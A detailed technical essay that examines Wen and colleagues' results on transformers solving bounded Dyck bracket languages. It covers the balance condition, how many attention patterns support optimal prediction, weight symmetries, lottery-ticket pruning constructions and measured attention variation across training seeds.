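The other half of Theorem 1 shows that a great many attention patterns satisfy the balance condition and that each can belong to a perfect model, so the condition reveals little about attention. Given any second-layer scores that satisfy the condition, Wen and colleagues construct value vectors and a feed-forward network that make the model's predictions optimal at every length. The model can therefore predict optimally whether the scores favour the last open bracket on a given string or nearly ignore it.

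### Building a model around the scores

The construction assigns each kind of opening bracket a direction of its own. Dyck(2, 4) has eight kinds, one for each combination of two types and four depths. An opening bracket of type t at depth d has the value vector b, and its partner has a multiple of the same vector with the opposite sign:

$$\mathbf u^{\text{open}}_{t,d}=\mathbf b_{t,d},\qquad \mathbf u^{\text{close}}_{t,d-1}=-e^{\gamma_{t,d}}\,\mathbf b_{t,d}$$

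Here γ is the score gap between the two brackets. Softmax gives the opening bracket e^γ times as much weight as its partner, and the factor in the partner's value vector exactly offsets this. One factor per pair is enough because a balanced model has the same gap for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. The start token belongs to no pair, so its value can be zero.

Once the matched pairs have cancelled, only the open brackets contribute. A prefix of depth d has exactly one open bracket at each depth from 1 to d. If the one at depth j has type t_j and enters the second layer as the vector x_j, the sum at the last position is, up to a positive factor,

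$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} e^{S(\mathbf x_j,\mathbf q)}\,\mathbf b_{t_j,\,j}$$

This vector contains the type of the open bracket at every level of the stack. The residual connection adds the last token's own vector, which gives the current depth, and a feed-forward network uses that depth to pick out the type of the top bracket. Wen and colleagues use six layers for this network, whereas the standard feed-forward network that Yang and colleagues define has two.

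In the depth-matching network of Yao and colleagues, attention finds the last open bracket, and the feed-forward network only turns its type into a prediction. In this network, attention collects the whole stack, and the feed-forward network finds the last open bracket. An attention map would therefore show the search only in Yao and colleagues' network.

The bracket type is no harder to read off in longer strings. At most four brackets are open at once, and each gets one of a fixed set of scores, so the sum has only finitely many possible directions. The number of other tokens in the string affects only the sum's size, which LayerNorm removes.

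### Two attention patterns with the same prediction

After the prefix "[ ( )", the next closing bracket must be "]". Let a, b and c be the directions for "[" at depth 1, "(" at depth 2 and "(" at depth 3, each with length one and mean zero. The table shows what the last position receives from each token under uniform attention and under a second pattern with invented weights that also satisfy the balance condition.

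| Token | Depth | Weight (uniform) | Value (uniform) | Weight (uneven) | Value (uneven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| [ | 1 | 1/6 | a | 1/16 | a |
| ( | 2 | 1/6 | b | 6/16 | b |
| ( | 3 | 1/6 | c | 4/16 | c |
| ) | 2 | 1/6 | −c | 2/16 | −2c |
| ) | 1 | 1/6 | −b | 2/16 | −3b |
| Weighted sum | | | a/6 | | a/16 |

Under uniform attention, all gaps are zero, so each closing bracket has the negative of its partner's value. The two round pairs cancel and leave a/6. Under the uneven pattern, the outer round pair has weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and the inner pair in the ratio 2 to 1, but the values of the closing brackets compensate, so the pairs still cancel and leave a/16. LayerNorm turns both sums into a, so the feed-forward network receives the same input in both models and predicts "]". For "( ( )", the direction for "(" at depth 1 would replace a, and both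 models would predict ")" as the only legal closing bracket.

The uneven pattern gives the last open bracket about 6% of the weight, no more than it gives the start token. The largest weight, 37.5%, goes to a round bracket that has already been closed. The model's prediction is perfect, but someone looking for a stack in this attention map would probably conclude that the model had lost track of the square bracket.

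When more than one bracket is open, two balanced models can make the same prediction from different vectors. In the prefix "[ (", both brackets are open. Uniform attention gives them equal weight, so after LayerNorm their directions have coefficients of 0.71 each. A model that gave the "(" six times as much weight as the "[" would have coefficients of 0.16 for "[" and 0.99 for "(". The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward network only needs to check which direction for depth 2 is present. In both models it is the round bracket's direction, so both predict ")".

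### Counting the free scores

The count below for Dyck(2, 4) follows from the balance condition, though it does not come from Wen and colleagues. It shows how much freedom the condition leaves.

Six kinds of closing bracket leave at least one bracket open. Each assigns a score to the start token and to each of the 16 kinds of bracket, for 102 scores in all. Adding the same constant to all of a position's scores does not change the softmax output, so the start token's score can be fixed at zero, which leaves 96 scores. The condition imposes 40 independent equations on these, so 56 scores are free.

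Building the table from scratch also gives 56. Each of the eight kinds of matched pair has a gap, which takes eight numbers. Each of the six attending brackets also has a number for how much it attends to each pair overall, which takes another 48. All 56 can be any real numbers, and they are all zero under uniform attention.

For k bracket types and a depth limit of D, the same reasoning gives

$$\underbrace{2k^2D(D-1)}_{\text{scores}}-\underbrace{kD\,\big(k(D-1)-1\big)}_{\text{equations}}=\underbrace{kD\,\big(k(D-1)+1\big)}_{\text{free}}$$

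The balance condition leaves more than half of the scores free, however large the language. In Dyck(20, 10), for example, 36,200 of 72,000 are free.

The count leaves out the other ten kinds of bracket in Dyck(2, 4): the eight opening ones and the two closing ones that empty the stack. The condition doesn't restrict the scores these brackets assign, because a model can predict correctly at those positions from the last token's own vector.

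On "[ ( )", the free scores can give the open "[" any share of the attention strictly between 0 and 100%. A balanced model can therefore look stack-like on this string, but no model with a minimal first layer can look stack-like on every string.

### Uniform attention in both layers

All of this assumes a first layer that supplies type and depth. Wen and colleagues show in Corollary 1 that the first layer can have uniform attention too, so a transformer can solve the task without any selective attention.

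Yang and colleagues include uniform attention in their collection of standard recipes. Setting the query and key matrices to zero produces it. In the first layer, the average over the visible tokens needs to contain two numbers. One is the bracket count, where each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1. The other is the start token's share, where the start token contributes 1 and each bracket 0.

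| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | [ | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| Visible tokens, with start | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Average bracket count | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Start token's share | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Ratio of the two | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In this minimal first layer, the ratio of the two averages is the depth. Both averages shrink by the same factor as the string gets longer, and LayerNorm removes that factor. The residual connection then adds the token's type, and the feed-forward network gives each combination of type and depth its own vector.

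The start token's share of the attention replaces the extra 1/i term that Yao and colleagues need, so the model can work without a position encoding.

With neither a start token nor a position encoding, the model fails on very simple strings. In Dyck(2, 4), "((" can be followed by a third opening bracket, but "((((" has reached the depth limit and must be followed by ")". Every token in both strings has the same vector after each layer, so the model makes the same prediction for both prefixes and is wrong on at least one.

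This example is safer than Wen and colleagues' general statement that uniform attention cannot distinguish a prefix from the same prefix written twice. That statement holds for one layer, but with two layers and a mask on later tokens, it can fail for a prefix such as "([". In "([([", the third token attends to two round brackets and one square one, a mixture that no token in "([" attends to, and the second layer can detect the difference.

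Wen and colleagues also checked whether training can find such solutions. They fixed the attention to be uniform, trained the remaining weights, and got accuracy above 99%. A model that reads only the current token would be right about 81% of the time. With the settings of their main experiments, about five in eight closing brackets in a long string come directly after their partner. The model would get these right and have to guess between two types for the rest. The uniform models must therefore have retrieved the types of earlier brackets, even though their attention did not single those brackets out.

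However, the experiment forces the attention to be uniform, so it provides no evidence that unrestricted training would produce this pattern. An accuracy of 99% also doesn't show that matched brackets cancel exactly.

Two other papers use a simpler task, judging whether a string with one bracket type is balanced, and restrict what training can change. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), the internal weights stay at their random starting values. Training only the embeddings gave 100% accuracy, and training only the final output map gave 92.3%. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) reports 94.4% for an attention-only transformer with random parameters, compared with 100% for a fully trained one.

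These results suggest that a transformer can balance brackets without learning its query and key matrices, but they are weaker evidence about attention patterns than the uniform models are. Even when the matrices are frozen, training the embeddings changes the queries and keys, which can change the attention pattern. Balancing a single type of bracket also requires only counting.

### How wide the vectors have to be

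In the sufficiency proof, each kind of token must get the value vector that the construction requires. A linear map can produce these value vectors if the vectors from the first layer are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. There are 2kD kinds of bracket and one start token, so each first-layer vector needs at least 2kD + 1 entries. This is 17 for Dyck(2, 4), well below the 50 that Wen and colleagues use in their main experiments, and 401 for Dyck(20, 10). The stack-like construction of Yao and colleagues needs far fewer entries, because the number grows only with the logarithm of k.

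As Wen and colleagues state it, the theorem requires only that the 2k + 1 encodings at each depth (five vectors for two bracket types) be linearly independent. Their proof uses a stronger condition, and the weaker one is not enough.

To see why, suppose that each vector has one block of entries for the token's type and a separate block for its depth. Each type has its own entry, so the vectors at any one depth are linearly independent. Now compare these two prefixes:

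| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prefix that needs ")" | [ | ( | ( | ) |
| A prefix that needs "]" | ( | [ | ( | ) |
| Depth after the token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both prefixes contain one "[", two "(" and one ")", and both have depths 1, 2, 3 and 2. Under uniform attention, their type blocks therefore have the same average, and so do their depth blocks. These averages do not record which type occurred at which depth. The last tokens are also identical, so the feed-forward network gets the same input for both prefixes, whatever the value matrix is. Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition, but no choice of the remaining second-layer weights can make this model correct.

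The first layer can avoid this problem by giving each combination of bracket type and depth its own vector entry, as the full requirement guarantees. Corollary 1 still holds because its first-layer feed-forward network can produce such vectors when there are enough entries.

The proof needs a width of 2kD + 1, but narrower solutions can exist. With uniform attention, a model could store the stack of Dyck(2, 4) in a single number. An opening bracket at depth d would add 3^(d−1) if it is round and twice that if it is square, and the matching closing bracket would subtract the same amount. The stack "[ (" then gives 2 + 3 = 5, and "( [" gives 1 + 6 = 7. Every stack has a different total because the brackets act as base-3 digits. The start token can supply a constant for comparison, so the total can still be recovered after LayerNorm. However, different stacks can end up with very similar vectors,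 which the feed-forward network has to tell apart.

### The order of LayerNorm and the residual connection

A more serious limit is that the construction does not work for the standard GPT order, in which the residual connection comes before LayerNorm. With that order, balance is no longer sufficient for strings of unlimited length.

The two prefixes "[ ( )" and "( ( )" show how quickly the trace of the open bracket fades in that order. Suppose the last token's own vector has length one and is perpendicular to the directions that encode the open bracket. The table gives the distance between the two vectors that reach the feed-forward network, both for the prefixes alone and with 200 copies of "()" appended to each.

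| Visible tokens | LayerNorm first | Residual connection first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.41 | 0.23 |
| 406 | 1.41 | 0.0035 |

Larger value vectors would delay the fading but not prevent it. They don't grow with the string length n, and with a minimal first layer, the weight on any one bracket shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. For strings up to some fixed length, the two vectors still differ, and a sufficiently sensitive feed-forward network can separate them.

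Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, study this kind of fading on a different task, where the model must predict which tokens have not yet appeared. They consider one-layer models with constant attention and no LayerNorm. Suppose such a model separates legal from illegal tokens by a margin C on inputs of one and two tokens. Under a further condition, their theorem then guarantees a margin of only 2C/s on inputs of s tokens, or C/4 for eight tokens. They propose normalizing the attention output to undo this loss of margin.

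They also tested this idea on Dyck(8, 10) by training 100 two-layer transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens and comparing four placements of the normalization step. On longer strings, the models that normalize after attention came closer to the correct next-token probabilities than those that normalize only each block's inputs.

Two of the three successful placements normalize the attention output before adding it, like the order that Wen and colleagues prefer. The third normalizes after the addition, as in the order for which sufficiency fails. Its success is consistent with the theory, which concerns unbounded length, but suggests that the caveat may matter little on strings a few times longer than those in training. The experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism, because these models have four heads and a position encoding, and Zsámboki and colleagues did not measure whether matched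 brackets cancel.

### Larger models

A transformer with two layers and one head is very small, but Wen and colleagues argue that larger transformers have at least as much freedom in their attention patterns, because a larger model can contain the smaller one.

A wider model can use the small model's weights and leave its extra entries at zero. If the original value vectors have mean zero, the extra zeros don't change the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. A deeper model can add layers that do nothing. If a layer's value matrix is zero, attention contributes nothing and the residual connection passes each vector on unchanged. The feed-forward network must then also return its input unchanged, and according to Yang and colleagues, a standard two-layer network can do this exactly.

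An idle layer has no effect on the output, so its query and key matrices can be anything. Its attention could follow the stack perfectly, as a textbook parser suggests. Someone who examined only that layer would not see that the prediction came entirely from two other layers with uniform attention.

Idle layers may be rare in practice, since nothing obvious in training favors leaving a layer unused. More generally, training won't necessarily find more solutions just because more exist. Nearly every seed could still lead to the same solution, and only training runs can show whether that happens.

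## What a single weight matrix can show

Many attention patterns can solve the bracket task. The weights that produce these patterns are hard to interpret one matrix at a time, because two models can compute the same function with different matrices, or share a matrix and still compute different functions.

### The same scores from different matrices

The score that one position gives another depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, W_K^⊤W_Q. Take any invertible matrix A, multiply W_Q by A, and multiply W_K by the inverse transpose of A. The two changes cancel:

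$$(A^{-\top}W_K)^\top(A\,W_Q)=W_K^\top A^{-1}A\,W_Q=W_K^\top W_Q$$

For example, suppose that a head receives only the bracket type, as (1, 0) for round and (0, 1) for square, and that W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix. Each bracket then gives a score of 1 to brackets of its own type and 0 to the others. Now choose

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

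The new W_Q is A, and the new W_K is its inverse transpose.

| Bracket type | Old query | Old key | New query | New key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |

The dot product of the new round query and the new round key is 2 − 1 = 1, and that of the new round query and the new square key is −2 + 2 = 0. The other two scores also stay the same, so the attention pattern and everything computed from it stay the same. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the scores are still unchanged when the model adds a constant vector to its queries and another to its keys, as long as those vectors change in the same way as the matrices.

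The head does the same thing with the old and new weights, even though the old W_Q alone could be read as keeping the two bracket types apart and the new one as mixing them. Because A can be any invertible matrix, W_Q could have been any invertible 2-by-2 matrix. In general, W_Q by itself shows only one thing about the scores, which is which directions of its input have no effect on them.

This freedom does not affect an account of the algorithm, because which positions attend to which, and what information they retrieve, are the same for equivalent pairs of matrices. The balance condition contains W_K and W_Q only as the product W_K^⊤W_Q, so if one pair satisfies it, every equivalent pair does. Since equivalent pairs produce the same attention patterns, this freedom cannot explain why Wen and colleagues found different patterns across seeds.

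Rescaling a head's queries and keys can affect measurements on a single weight matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simple case of multiplying the queries by a number and dividing the keys by the same number. If the number is ten, the gradient for W_Q (how strongly the loss responds to small changes in its entries) shrinks to a tenth, and the gradient for W_K becomes ten times larger. A ranking of heads by the size of these gradients can therefore change even though the model's function has not.

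Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, discuss an example that helps to explain why different seeds end with different matrices. They consider a network that multiplies its input by two 2-by-2 matrices, and train it by gradient flow, an idealized procedure with infinitely small steps. Three combinations of the weights then keep their starting values, whatever the training data. The same calculation applies to queries and keys, where the difference

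$$W_QW_Q^\top-W_KW_K^\top$$

stays constant. It is zero for the old pair of matrices in the example above but not for the new pair, so gradient flow could never lead from one to the other. Even if every seed found the same algorithm, the individual matrices would still depend on where training started. This rule is not exact for Adam, the training method that Wen and colleagues use.

### Other changes that leave the function alone

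McCann also lists another harmless change, reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward network. In the main experiments of Wen and colleagues, these networks have 50 hidden units, so a single layer has about 3 × 10^64 possible orderings. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses reorderings and other changes of this kind to align independently trained models before interpolating between their weights. Without such alignment, comparing two matrices entry by entry could reveal large differences between models that compute the same function.

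The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes further changes that preserve the output of layers with several heads. Such a layer usually multiplies each head's output by another matrix, so an invertible change to the values can cancel in the same way as one to the queries. The heads can also be reordered. The models of Wen and colleagues have one head and no separate output matrix, but if LayerNorm has no floor, doubling every entry of W_V still has no effect, because LayerNorm discards the size of the attention output.

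Rotary position encoding leaves less freedom to change the query and key matrices. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and any change to the matrices must be compatible with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) reports that the only rotations still allowed are independent ones within pairs of coordinates. For queries with 50 entries, this reduces the number of free angles from 1,225 to 25. The bracket models of Wen and colleagues use either no position encoding or one that adds a number to the input, so this restriction does not apply to them.

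Merging W_Q and W_K into their product removes the ambiguity between these two matrices, but *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) finds that different parameters can still give the same function when a merged attention layer has more than one head. If two heads have the same attention pattern, for instance, they can split the information they retrieve between them in any proportion. One head might then have tiny values only because the other retrieves most of the information. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also works with merged matrices, and reduces comparing two multi-head layers to determining when a multi-head layer always outputs zero.

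### The same matrix in different networks

The two-type head also illustrates the reverse problem. If W_Q is still the identity but W_K gives round brackets the key (0, 1) and square brackets the key (1, 0), each bracket gives a score of 1 to brackets of the other type and 0 to its own. The head now attends more to the opposite type, even though W_Q has not changed.

Wen and colleagues prove a much more general result about large transformers with random weights. They change these transformers only by pruning, which here means setting some individual weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. A 2-by-2 matrix has 16 pruned versions, because each of its four weights can be kept or set to zero.

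Theorem 3 states that for any transformer with L layers, a sufficiently wide random transformer with 4L layers can, with high probability, be pruned to approximate it. For a two-layer bracket model, the random transformer has eight layers. On inputs up to a chosen length, the pruned transformer's error is at most a chosen fraction ε of the size of the input. The required width grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

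The theorem assumes that the random weights come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and that no weight matrix in the target makes a vector longer. The random transformer's feed-forward networks have four layers, while the target's have two. The proof uses the version of LayerNorm with a floor, because without it a tiny error in a very short vector could become large. Wen and colleagues also give each LayerNorm a switch to bypass it, because its effect is hard to undo.

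### Building a weight from random numbers

The proof extends a result on ordinary feed-forward networks from *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020). Suppose the target has a weight of 0.30 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.35, 0.17, −0.81 and 0.44. The closest single number is 0.17, which is off by 0.13, but 0.62 and −0.35 add up to 0.27, which is off by only 0.03. Each additional random number doubles the number of possible sums, so a few more numbers allow a much better approximation.

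A network can form such a sum by sending the same input through several hidden units and adding the results. Pruning removes the units outside the chosen subset. The construction therefore uses two random layers for every layer of the target.

This literature is named after the lottery ticket hypothesis of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. They proposed that a random network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on their own. According to the strong version, some subnetworks are accurate without any training. Eran Malach and colleagues proved this for feed-forward networks, but for a target of width d and depth l, their random network had to be wider than the target by a factor of about d⁴l². Pensia and colleagues reduced this factor to about log(dl). For width 50 and depth 2, the factor falls from 25 million to about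 5, ignoring constants.

### How layers imitate other layers

To extend the result to transformers, Wen and colleagues use two consecutive random layers for each layer of the target. They prune the first layer's value matrix to zero, so its attention has no effect. That layer's feed-forward network passes on each token's vector x and a transformed copy, which the second layer needs.

The later layer has to produce the target's values, W_V x, but pruning cannot generally turn a random matrix into W_V. Instead, pruning reduces the later layer's value matrix to a small invertible block B, and the earlier layer computes B⁻¹W_V x. The later layer then multiplies this by B to get W_V x.

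The proof prunes the random query and key matrices so that their product is close to the product of the target's W_Q and W_K. This is enough to match the attention scores, so the two matrices don't have to match the target's individually. This freedom makes the imitation easier, but it is also why W_Q is uninformative by itself. Finally, the later layer's feed-forward network imitates the target's.

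The L pairs use 2L of the 4L layers. Each of the other 2L layers acts as the identity, like the idle layers in a deeper model. Pruning sets the layer's value matrix to zero, and its feed-forward network can return its input unchanged because every number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Small errors can grow from layer to layer, so each part must be more accurate than the final result. For a two-layer target and a LayerNorm floor of 1, the bounds in the proof require some parts to be accurate to within about 10⁻²⁹ times the final tolerance. Ordinary computer arithmetic is far less precise than that, although a proof with tighter bounds might require much less accuracy.

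Corollary 3 relies on the fact that the spare layers can be anywhere in the network. For any weight matrix in the random transformer, the pairs can be arranged so that the matrix falls in a spare layer. The remaining layers could then be pruned to imitate either a correct bracket model, which predicts "]" after "[", or a model that repeats whichever type closed last, which predicts ")" there if a round bracket closed last. The chosen matrix is the same after pruning in both networks, so examining it alone cannot show which network it comes from.

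The proof supports an even stronger statement. The two networks can share all their spare layers, so every matrix in half of their layers could be identical and they would still compute different functions.

### What the theorem means for reading weights

The corollary shows that no single weight matrix has to determine what a network computes. But the shared matrix need not look meaningful. It is all zeros if it is the value matrix of a spare layer, and it can be noise if it is a query matrix. An idle layer with stack-like attention would be more misleading, because its query matrix would look informative.

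Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, also prune query and key matrices together so that their product matches the target's, but their construction needs no additional attention layers. They call it the first proof that attention contains such subnetworks, although Theorem 3 appeared two years earlier. Their result covers transformers without normalization layers. It does not lead to Corollary 3 in the same way, because the corollary depends on a spare layer to hold the inspected matrix, and their construction has none.

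Neither proof shows that training produces networks of this kind. Training adjusts the weights gradually, whereas these proofs rely on selecting a subset of random weights. Pensia and colleagues note that finding good subsets is computationally hard in general. Otsuka and colleagues, however, used a search algorithm to prune random versions of GPT-2, an early language model, without training their weights. With suitably scaled query and key weights, the pruned models' loss on Wikipedia text approached that of trained models. This suggests that an algorithm can find useful subnetworks, but not that half the layers of an ordinary trained model are idle.

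The theorem also does not show that reading several weight matrices together fails. In the construction, anyone who looks at a spare layer's value matrix can tell that the layer's query matrix has no effect. All the weights together fully determine the function, and the theorem does not establish how many of them someone would need to examine in a typical trained model. Wen and colleagues warn against methods that rely on individual components alone, and say that this warning does not contradict work on whole circuits.

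Their own bracket models allow a test that works when several matrices are read together, but not with any one of them alone. With a minimal first layer for Dyck(2, 4), one can use the 17 possible first-layer vectors and the second layer's W_Q, W_K and W_V to calculate how much each bracket contributes to the sum at every kind of closing bracket. Checking whether every matched pair cancels takes 48 sums, one for each of the eight kinds of pair at each of the six relevant kinds of closing bracket. If any of these sums is not zero, the model cannot predict optimally on strings of every length.

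## What standard training produces

The balance condition allows a huge range of attention patterns, but training could still produce the same one in every run. Wen and colleagues therefore trained transformers on Dyck(2, 4) to test whether the stack-like pattern is "the norm or the exception in practice", and concluded that it is the exception. Their experiments show clearly that runs with similar accuracy can have very different attention, but they provide weaker evidence about how rare the stack-like pattern is.

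The main models have two layers with one head each and a width of 50. Wen and colleagues trained them with Adam on strings shorter than 28 tokens, with an opening probability of 0.5. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly.

### Attention maps from different runs

Wen and colleagues show second-layer attention maps for four standard GPT models, two with a position encoding and two without. The encoding, taken from Yao and colleagues, is the position divided by a fixed maximum. Boxes on the maps mark the last open bracket for each position, so a stack-like model would have its darkest cells inside the boxes. Wen and colleagues report that typical patterns do not match the boxes exactly.

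The two models with a position encoding have different seeds, widths (200 and 50) and learning rates (0.0003 and 0.003, respectively). Any of these differences could explain why their maps differ. The two models without a position encoding have the same width and learning rate as each other.

A second set of attention maps, for prefixes instead of complete strings, shows the effect of the seed more clearly because both models in each pair have the same setup. The two models without a position encoding differ in whether they attend to the current position or to the start of the string, and the difference grows on longer prefixes. Wen and colleagues also show third-layer maps from four three-layer models, trained with seeds 0 to 3, and these look very different from one another.

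### Fixing the first layer

Some of this variety could come from the first layer, because two second layers that receive different vectors may need different attention. To remove this source, Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed encoding of bracket type and depth. As Wen and colleagues explain in their slides, they froze this minimal first layer and trained everything else until it converged. They tried three encodings:

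| Encoding | Entries in Dyck(2, 4) | Vector for "[" at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 16 | A single 1, in the entry reserved for "[" at depth 1 |
| Separate | 8 | A 1 for "[" and another 1 for depth 1 |
| Directional | 6 | A 1 for "[", followed by the depth direction (0.98, 0.20) |

The directional encoding comes from Yao and colleagues' construction. The maps differ between encodings, and Wen and colleagues report that most are not stack-like.

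Part of this difference follows from the encodings. Uniform attention is enough with the combined encoding but fails with the other two because they store type and depth in different entries. The three kinds of model have different sets of solutions available before training starts.

For the combined encoding, Wen and colleagues show two runs with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.003, and the two attention maps differ noticeably. They write that their theorem predicts this, but the theorem does not predict whether two training runs will find different patterns. These runs also differ from the main setup in their width, which the training notes give as 500, and at least one of the models has no feed-forward network or residual connection in the trained layer.

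### Measuring the difference between two maps

A few maps cannot show how much seeds differ in general, so Wen and colleagues also define a numerical measure. The attention variation between two models is the sum of the squared differences between their attention weights on the same input. If A and B are the two attention patterns, with one row for each attending position, it is

$$\text{Variation}(A,B)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\,(A_{ij}-B_{ij})^2$$

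Each row contributes separately. For the last position of "[(())", which can see six tokens including the start token, some possible contributions are:

| First model's row | Second model's row | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 0 |
| Random | Random | 0.24 on average |
| Uniform | All weight on "[" | 0.83 |
| All weight on "[" | All weight on the last token | 2 |

Each row contributes at most 2, and it reaches 2 only when each model puts all its weight on a single token and the two tokens differ.

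Wen and colleagues trained each architecture from 40 random starting points and averaged the variation between the resulting models. The test input was a string of about 15 tokens containing brackets of both types and at all depths. They then repeated the experiment on prefixes, with 30 models for the minimal first layer.

| Model | Main experiment | Prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear position encoding | 2.20 | 11.92 |
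| No position encoding | 2.27 | 14.51 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 (combined encoding) | 0.34 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 | not given |

Position encoding makes little difference to how much the patterns vary between models in the main experiment. It could still change the patterns themselves, because the measure compares only models of the same kind.

In the main experiment, the variation in attention among the standard models is close to the random baseline, which Wen and colleagues take to mean that different seeds learn very different attention. On prefixes, the variation is at least about five times as high. They attribute this to some models attending to the current position and others to the start.

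Models with a minimal first layer vary by far the least across seeds. Wen and colleagues suggest that the layer's constraints strongly push training towards similar solutions. This somewhat complicates their broader argument, because Theorem 1 proves that many attention patterns can work in these same models. The large differences appear in models with an ordinary first layer, which the theorem does not directly cover, so the existence of many solutions does not by itself explain why ordinary training runs differ.

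### Why variation can exceed the random baseline

Trained models can differ more than random patterns do because the random patterns are diffuse. Wen and colleagues generated them by drawing random weights that add up to one in each row. In a long row, most of these weights are small, so two random rows are fairly similar.

Suppose that every possible set of weights for a row is equally likely. Two random rows with n visible tokens then contribute, on average,

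$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n(n+1)}$$

This is 0.33 for two visible tokens and 0.09 for 19. The contributions for a 19-token string add up to 3.30, close to the baseline of 3.33 that Wen and colleagues report for strings of this length.

Suppose instead that each row puts all its weight on one randomly chosen token. These patterns are just as random, but their expected variation is 30.9. The maximum for 19 tokens is 36, because the first token can attend only to itself and each of the other 18 rows can contribute at most 2, or 38 if the start token has a row of its own. The reported baseline is therefore far below the maximum, and whether a given variation counts as large depends on how sharp the patterns are.

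This makes the figure of 2.20 hard to interpret. Two diffuse maps can reach it by differing slightly in every row, while two sharp maps can reach nearly the same value by differing completely in one row and matching exactly in the rest. Few people would call those two sharp maps unrelated.

The average also does not show whether the models fall into groups. If 40 models split evenly between two patterns, 400 of the 780 pairs would contain one model of each kind. If the two patterns differed by about 28, the average would be 14.5 even if all models within a group were identical. A difference of that size is possible on a prefix of 28 tokens, where the maximum is at least 54. The high figure for prefixes could thus reflect two families of solutions instead of dozens, which would fit the contrast between attention to the current position and attention to the start.

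The average can also be low when one model differs greatly from the rest, because each model appears in only 39 of the 780 pairs, or one in twenty. If 39 models were identical and the 40th differed from each of them by 4.8, the average would be 0.24, the same as for the minimal first layer.

Attention variation also gives equal weight to rows where the model has to retrieve an earlier bracket type and rows where it doesn't. At least half the tokens in any valid prefix are opening brackets, and the model doesn't have to retrieve an earlier type in the rows for those tokens. If the first layer has already supplied the depth, second-layer attention is unnecessary in those rows, so two models could differ there while matching brackets in exactly the same way.

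Two models can have identical attention maps and still use different mechanisms. For example, if both have uniform attention in both layers, one could give each kind of opening bracket its own direction while the other stores the stack as a single number.

### Differences between layers

Wen and colleagues also measured variation in each layer separately, for models with two or three layers trained on four languages. They averaged over 40 randomly sampled strings of 19 tokens. These models add a residual connection after LayerNorm to match the theory more closely, so the per-layer figures are not directly comparable with 2.20 and 2.27.

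| Language | First layer (two-layer model) | Second layer (two-layer model) | First layer (three-layer model) | Second layer (three-layer model) | Third layer (three-layer model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck(2, 4) | 0.05 | 7.72 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 24.06 |
| Dyck(2, 8) | 0.09 | 7.58 | 0.06 | 5.56 | 23.59 |
| Dyck(3, 4) | 0.18 | 9.31 | 0.23 | 8.43 | 25.75 |
| Dyck(3, 8) | 0.18 | 7.00 | 0.15 | 6.28 | 25.45 |

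The first layers are well below the random baseline of 3.33, and all later layers are above it. Doubling the depth limit or adding a third bracket type changes the values somewhat but not this ordering.

A variation of around 24 is possible only if third-layer attention is fairly sharp. Attention weights are never negative, so the variation between two maps cannot exceed the sum of the squared weights in both maps. For a variation of 24, the squared weights must therefore sum to at least 12 per map on average, or about 0.6 per row. The largest weight in a row is at least as large as the sum of the row's squared weights, so the top token in a third-layer row receives at least about 60% of the attention on average. The top token often differs between models.

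This does not necessarily mean the models match brackets in different ways. Two layers are enough for the task, so the third may contribute little. If its attention output barely affects the prediction, where it attends barely affects the loss, and training will not strongly favor one target over another. Removing the third layer's attention from these models would test this explanation, but Wen and colleagues do not report that experiment.

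Wen and colleagues describe first-layer attention in the three-layer models as close to uniform. They do not describe the first layer of the two-layer models this way, but it varies about as little across seeds. We would expect near-uniform attention if the first layer computes depth as the hand-built networks do, by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one.

However, the attention weights show only that the head takes an average, and the value vectors determine what it averages. With suitable values, the same uniform weights could give the proportion of square brackets, the depth, or a mixture of both. If the value matrix were zero, the head would contribute nothing. Near-uniform attention is also common at the start of training, when small random queries and keys give all tokens similar scores, so the pattern may partly be left over from initialization because changing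 it would have done little to reduce the loss.

One could test the counting explanation by checking whether the values of opening and closing brackets have opposite effects, and whether later layers use the result. A model can contain depth information without depending on it in an obvious way. The models Sharma and colleagues studied also have a diffuse first layer. Depth can be read from their internal vectors, but removing the directions that encode it has little effect on accuracy.

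### How rare is the stack-like pattern?

In their introduction, Wen and colleagues write that standard training should not be expected to produce the stack-like attention that Ebrahimi and colleagues found. They are more cautious in the conclusion, where they write that interpretable patterns "can be infrequent" and that their results do not rule them out.

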